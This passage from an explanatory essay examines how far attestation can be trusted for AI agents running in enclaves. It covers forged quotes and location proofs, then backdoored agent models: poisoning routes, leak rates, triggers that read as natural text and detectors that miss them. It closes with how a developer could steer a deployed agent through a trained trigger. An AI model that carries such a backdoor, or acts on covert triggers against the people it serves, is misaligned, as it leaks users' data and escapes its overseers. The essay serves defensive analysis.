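The damage depends on which quote the attacker forges. If the attacker forges the model server's quote and a genuine wrapper accepts it, the attacker can read the prompts and choose the answers, roughly as an ordinary model provider could, but the wrapper still enforces its spending cap. The agent's users have been told that nobody has this power, so they may have dropped precautions such as a vote among several models.

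An attacker can deceive new counterparts without access to the real agent's machine. One key from a similar chip anywhere is enough, until the chip's maker revokes it. WireTap used this method against Secret, a blockchain that keeps its data private. According to the Ritual employee's post, the researchers joined Secret's test network with a forged quote, and the network sent them its master secret.

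Counterparts should still take quotes into account, because most people who might want to cheat a lender don't have an interposer. But the equipment costs the same whether the fraud is worth $500 or $500,000, so forgeries are most likely where counterparts rely on a quote for the largest sums.

### Proving where the machine is

An ordinary quote shows what a machine is running but not where it is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding evidence from the data centre. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate component that records how the machine started. In this design, the cloud company certifies the TPM, and the enclave's quote must match the TPM's record. A quote from a machine in someone's garage would fail because it has no matching record from the cloud company.

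*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a simpler method that doesn't need a TPM. Each processor has a unique identifier, which the maker includes in the quote or in the certificates that come with it. The organisation that guards the machine signs a certificate for that identifier. The counterpart checks the quote as usual, then checks that the processor's identifier matches the one in the organisation's certificate. In tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

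A thief with a signing key from another chip would fail this check, because the maker's certificate ties the stolen key to the chip it came from. The organisation can also withdraw its certificate when it sells a machine or suspects an attack, without waiting for the maker.

Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, which covers only its own chips. AMD can issue special attestation keys to cloud companies. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of machines whose location its members have verified, for instance by visiting them. The register doesn't require a cloud company's cooperation, but visiting every machine is slow.

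Large cloud companies don't always provide such evidence. When the Ritual employee wrote the post, Google Cloud's TDX quotes contained no signature from Google. The employee noted that anyone could run the same published firmware in a basement and get an identical-looking attestation. Google was reportedly working on this. Amazon's enclaves, which Jin and colleagues used for their guardrail, do identify Amazon, but they don't encrypt memory, so counterparts have to trust the Amazon staff who have physical access to the machines.

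Proof of location makes the cloud company another trusted party. The counterpart needs the company to keep people away from the memory modules, but the enclave still keeps out the deployer. So although one reader of the post had some reason to ask whether this amounts to giving up on enclaves and trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the trust is narrower than that. A cloud company also has little reason to help a stranger cheat at running a small treasury, and it would lose far more than the treasury holds if customers found out.

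An employee could still take a bribe. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get the brief access their attack needs. SecurityWeek's report on Battering RAM, a 2025 attack on older memory, includes a similar list from the researchers. The certificate therefore supports a claim about who guards the machine, and the counterpart has to judge how well they guard it.

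Location evidence also doesn't rule out an attack through software. A deployer who rents a whole server can often install their own host software. On a vulnerable AMD server, they could try an attack like Mior remotely while the location certificate stayed valid. Rezabek and colleagues' version for rented servers also checks the host's software, but they built it for Intel TDX. Parties dealing with an agent on AMD hardware would want to know who controls the host software as well as the building.

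Knowing the machine's location also helps protect against diverted connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found ways to divert an attested connection to a compromised machine. None of the seven methods they tested for tying the attestation to the connection prevented this. An agent that uses a rented model server is exposed because many servers run the same program and have the same measurement. Sakurai argues that checking the processor's identifier would limit the damage, since the wrapper could reject any machine outside the guarded data centre.

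### The makers themselves

A hardware maker could forge quotes without an interposer by certifying a key that was never inside a chip. A counterpart's software would accept quotes signed with that key. The maker could also give the key the identifier of a real processor in a guarded data centre, which would defeat Sakurai's check.

This would be an extraordinary risk for a company whose customers include banks and governments. But a government might force it to cooperate. The Ritual employee suggests that Intel and AMD probably keep the root keys for their chips and that a US national security letter, a demand for records that comes with a gag order, might compel them to hand over keys. The author calls this speculative.

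Counterparts who also trust NVIDIA must still trust the CPU maker just as much, because TEE.fail got past NVIDIA's check by forging only the CPU's quote. A malicious GPU could also return false answers to a sound CPU enclave.

A deployer can avoid relying on a single chip maker by running one copy of the agent on Intel hardware and another on AMD hardware, in different companies' data centres. A shared wallet would pay only if both copies signed. An attacker would have to break both machines to steal the money, although breaking one would be enough to stop payments. This protects the treasury's money better than the agent's secrets, because both copies can read the agent's prompts and an attacker needs only one copy to leak them.

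### What a hash leaves open

Even on sound hardware, the hash of the weights doesn't show what the model learned. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, define it for an agent that sees an observation o and chooses an action according to its policy π:

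- π(o) = the malicious policy, if o contains the trigger t
- π(o) = the normal policy, otherwise

They trained agents to send users' private data to an attacker's server after a trigger. One set of agents handled customer-service requests with tools, and another carried out tasks on websites. The models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers tested three ways for a backdoor to get in:

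| Route | Customer-service agents that leaked data | Web agents that leaked data |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker supplies some of the training examples | 97.1% with 100 bad examples | 99.1% with 454 bad examples |
| A developer downloads a backdoored model and trains it further on clean data | Over 90% | 100% |
| An attacker plants instructions in a tool or web page that the developer uses to collect examples | 100% | 91.7% |

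The attacker needed few examples. In the customer-service tests, 80 bad examples among about 4,000 good ones produced leaks in 1% of cases, but 100 were almost always enough. The backdoored agents performed their tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data. Rewarding a backdoored agent for completing ordinary tasks raised its success rate from 35% to about 45%, but the agent still leaked data in more than 99% of cases after a trigger.

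The company releasing a model could also be a victim of the third route. A stronger model collects the training examples by using websites, and an attacker who controls one of those sites can lead it to record a bad example. The company would then publish the backdoored weights in good faith, with a correct hash.

### How hard a backdoor is to find

Ordinary tests will almost certainly miss a backdoor. The supplier who tried 1,000 invoices without an error learned something about how the model handles similar invoices, but a model with a backdoor would also give normal answers to all of them. If the trigger were a particular sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a tester would have 10²⁵ possible sequences to try.

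The trigger can also look ordinary. One that Boisvert and colleagues give as an example is a notice about privacy regulations with a reference number. With 5% bad examples, natural text of about 100 tokens triggered the web agent in 98.2% of cases, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length. An attacker therefore has good reason to choose wording that nobody reading an invoice would notice.

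Boisvert and colleagues also used four guardrail models to try to catch the bad examples before training. The best result came on the planted web pages, where one guardrail found 69.3% of the bad examples without flagging any good ones. That still left more than 370 bad examples, and 225 had been enough to start producing leaks in an earlier test. On the customer-service data, no guardrail found more than about a fifth of the bad examples.

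Another detector compared the model's weights before and after training and looked for unusual activity in the directions that had changed. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks, so its alarms would be almost useless to an auditor. The researchers blame the sample of normal behaviour they used to calibrate it, so a better sample might help. An agent's counterpart would also need the original weights, which they won't have if the backdoor was there from the start.

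These are small models by the standards of late 2026, and other detection methods exist. Boisvert and colleagues cite 2026 work by Bullwinkel and colleagues on extracting triggers from a model's weights. Open weights at least let independent researchers try such methods. A clean result would be useful evidence about the exact file with the published hash, but these experiments give little reason to treat it as proof.

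### Control during operation and influence from training

A model provider sees each prompt before choosing a response, so it can react to whatever has happened. If supplier A bribes the provider on Tuesday morning, the treasury can start favouring A that afternoon. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because once the weights are in the enclave, a bribe can affect an answer only by changing the prompt.

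If the developer trained the model to prefer neatly written invoices, that preference will influence every payment, but the developer can't redirect it when a new supplier comes along. The developer could also have trained the model to start favouring supplier A on a certain date. The model would then do so without further action from the developer, who couldn't cancel the plan if A went bankrupt first.

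A trigger lets the developer regain some control of the model. The developer could train ten triggers, one for each approved supplier, and put the right one in an email or an invoice whenever they wanted that supplier paid. With the more general trigger mentioned earlier, a phrase that makes the model obey any message containing it, the developer could choose any action the wrapper allowed, as long as the message reached the model.

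| | Live model provider | Trained preference | Trained trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can respond to new events? | Yes | No | Yes, if a message reaches the model |
| Who can use it after launch? | The provider | Nobody | Anyone who knows the trigger |
| Do ordinary tests reveal it? | Rarely | Often | Almost never |
| Does the wrapper's cap still apply? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The wrapper can narrow this channel, for example by extracting the amount, date and supplier from each invoice and keeping all other text out of the prompt. An amount can still carry a signal, because there are 100,000 possible amounts up to $1,000, and a developer could have trained the model to react to $417.13. Rounding amounts would make such a signal harder to send. An agent that has to read emails or arbitrate disputes can't discard the text, so it remains much more exposed.

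### An upbringing or a remote control

Training can be compared to an upbringing. Parents shape their children's habits and values, but an adult who pays debts promptly because of a strict childhood isn't under the parents' control. Every model gets its dispositions from somewhere. If that alone counted as control, no agent could be free of it, and the term wouldn't help a counterpart choose between agents.

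This seems right for a trained preference. The preference may be unfair, and a developer who spread it through thousands of agents would have a lot of influence, but nobody can use it to choose a particular payment after launch. If the model favours one supplier in ordinary cases, counterparts should also be able to detect and measure this by repeatedly testing the published weights.

The comparison with parents fails if the developer has a reliable trigger. Parents who could make their adult child sign any cheque by saying a certain phrase would control that child's bank account, however rarely they used the phrase. The developer likewise controls the agent, under the same definition used for the provider, because the trigger lets the developer pick an action from the reachable set.

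Attestation can mislead a counterpart, who may read that nobody outside the enclave can choose the answers and stop looking for a trigger that lets an outsider control the agent. An agent that nobody can update will also keep any backdoor it has permanently. But attestation doesn't make a backdoor harder to find, and the fixed hash helps auditors. If the model were remote, the provider wouldn't need a backdoor, because it could choose the answers directly.

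Backdoors also overlap with ordinary weaknesses. Before the extra training, the instructions that Boisvert and colleagues planted already worked on the customer-service agent 17% of the time and on the web agent 41% of the time. Training raised these figures to 100% and about 92%. An outsider who finds a wording that reliably makes an untampered model pay has as much power as someone who planted one, so whether a reliable trigger exists matters more to a counterpart than who put it there.

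The deployer deserves particular suspicion, because a deployer who trains their own version of a model could build in a trigger, give up every password, lock the enclave and still direct the agent by email. The counterpart can reduce this risk by insisting on weights that a well-known developer had already published, with a matching hash. The deployer would then need that developer's help or have to find a trigger in the public model.

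A vote among models from different developers would protect against a trigger that works on only one of them. The models should not be derived from the same earlier model, since backdoors survived further training on clean data in the experiments. Models from different companies may also have learned from the same poisoned websites. The cap and the list of approved addresses remain the more dependable protection for the treasury.
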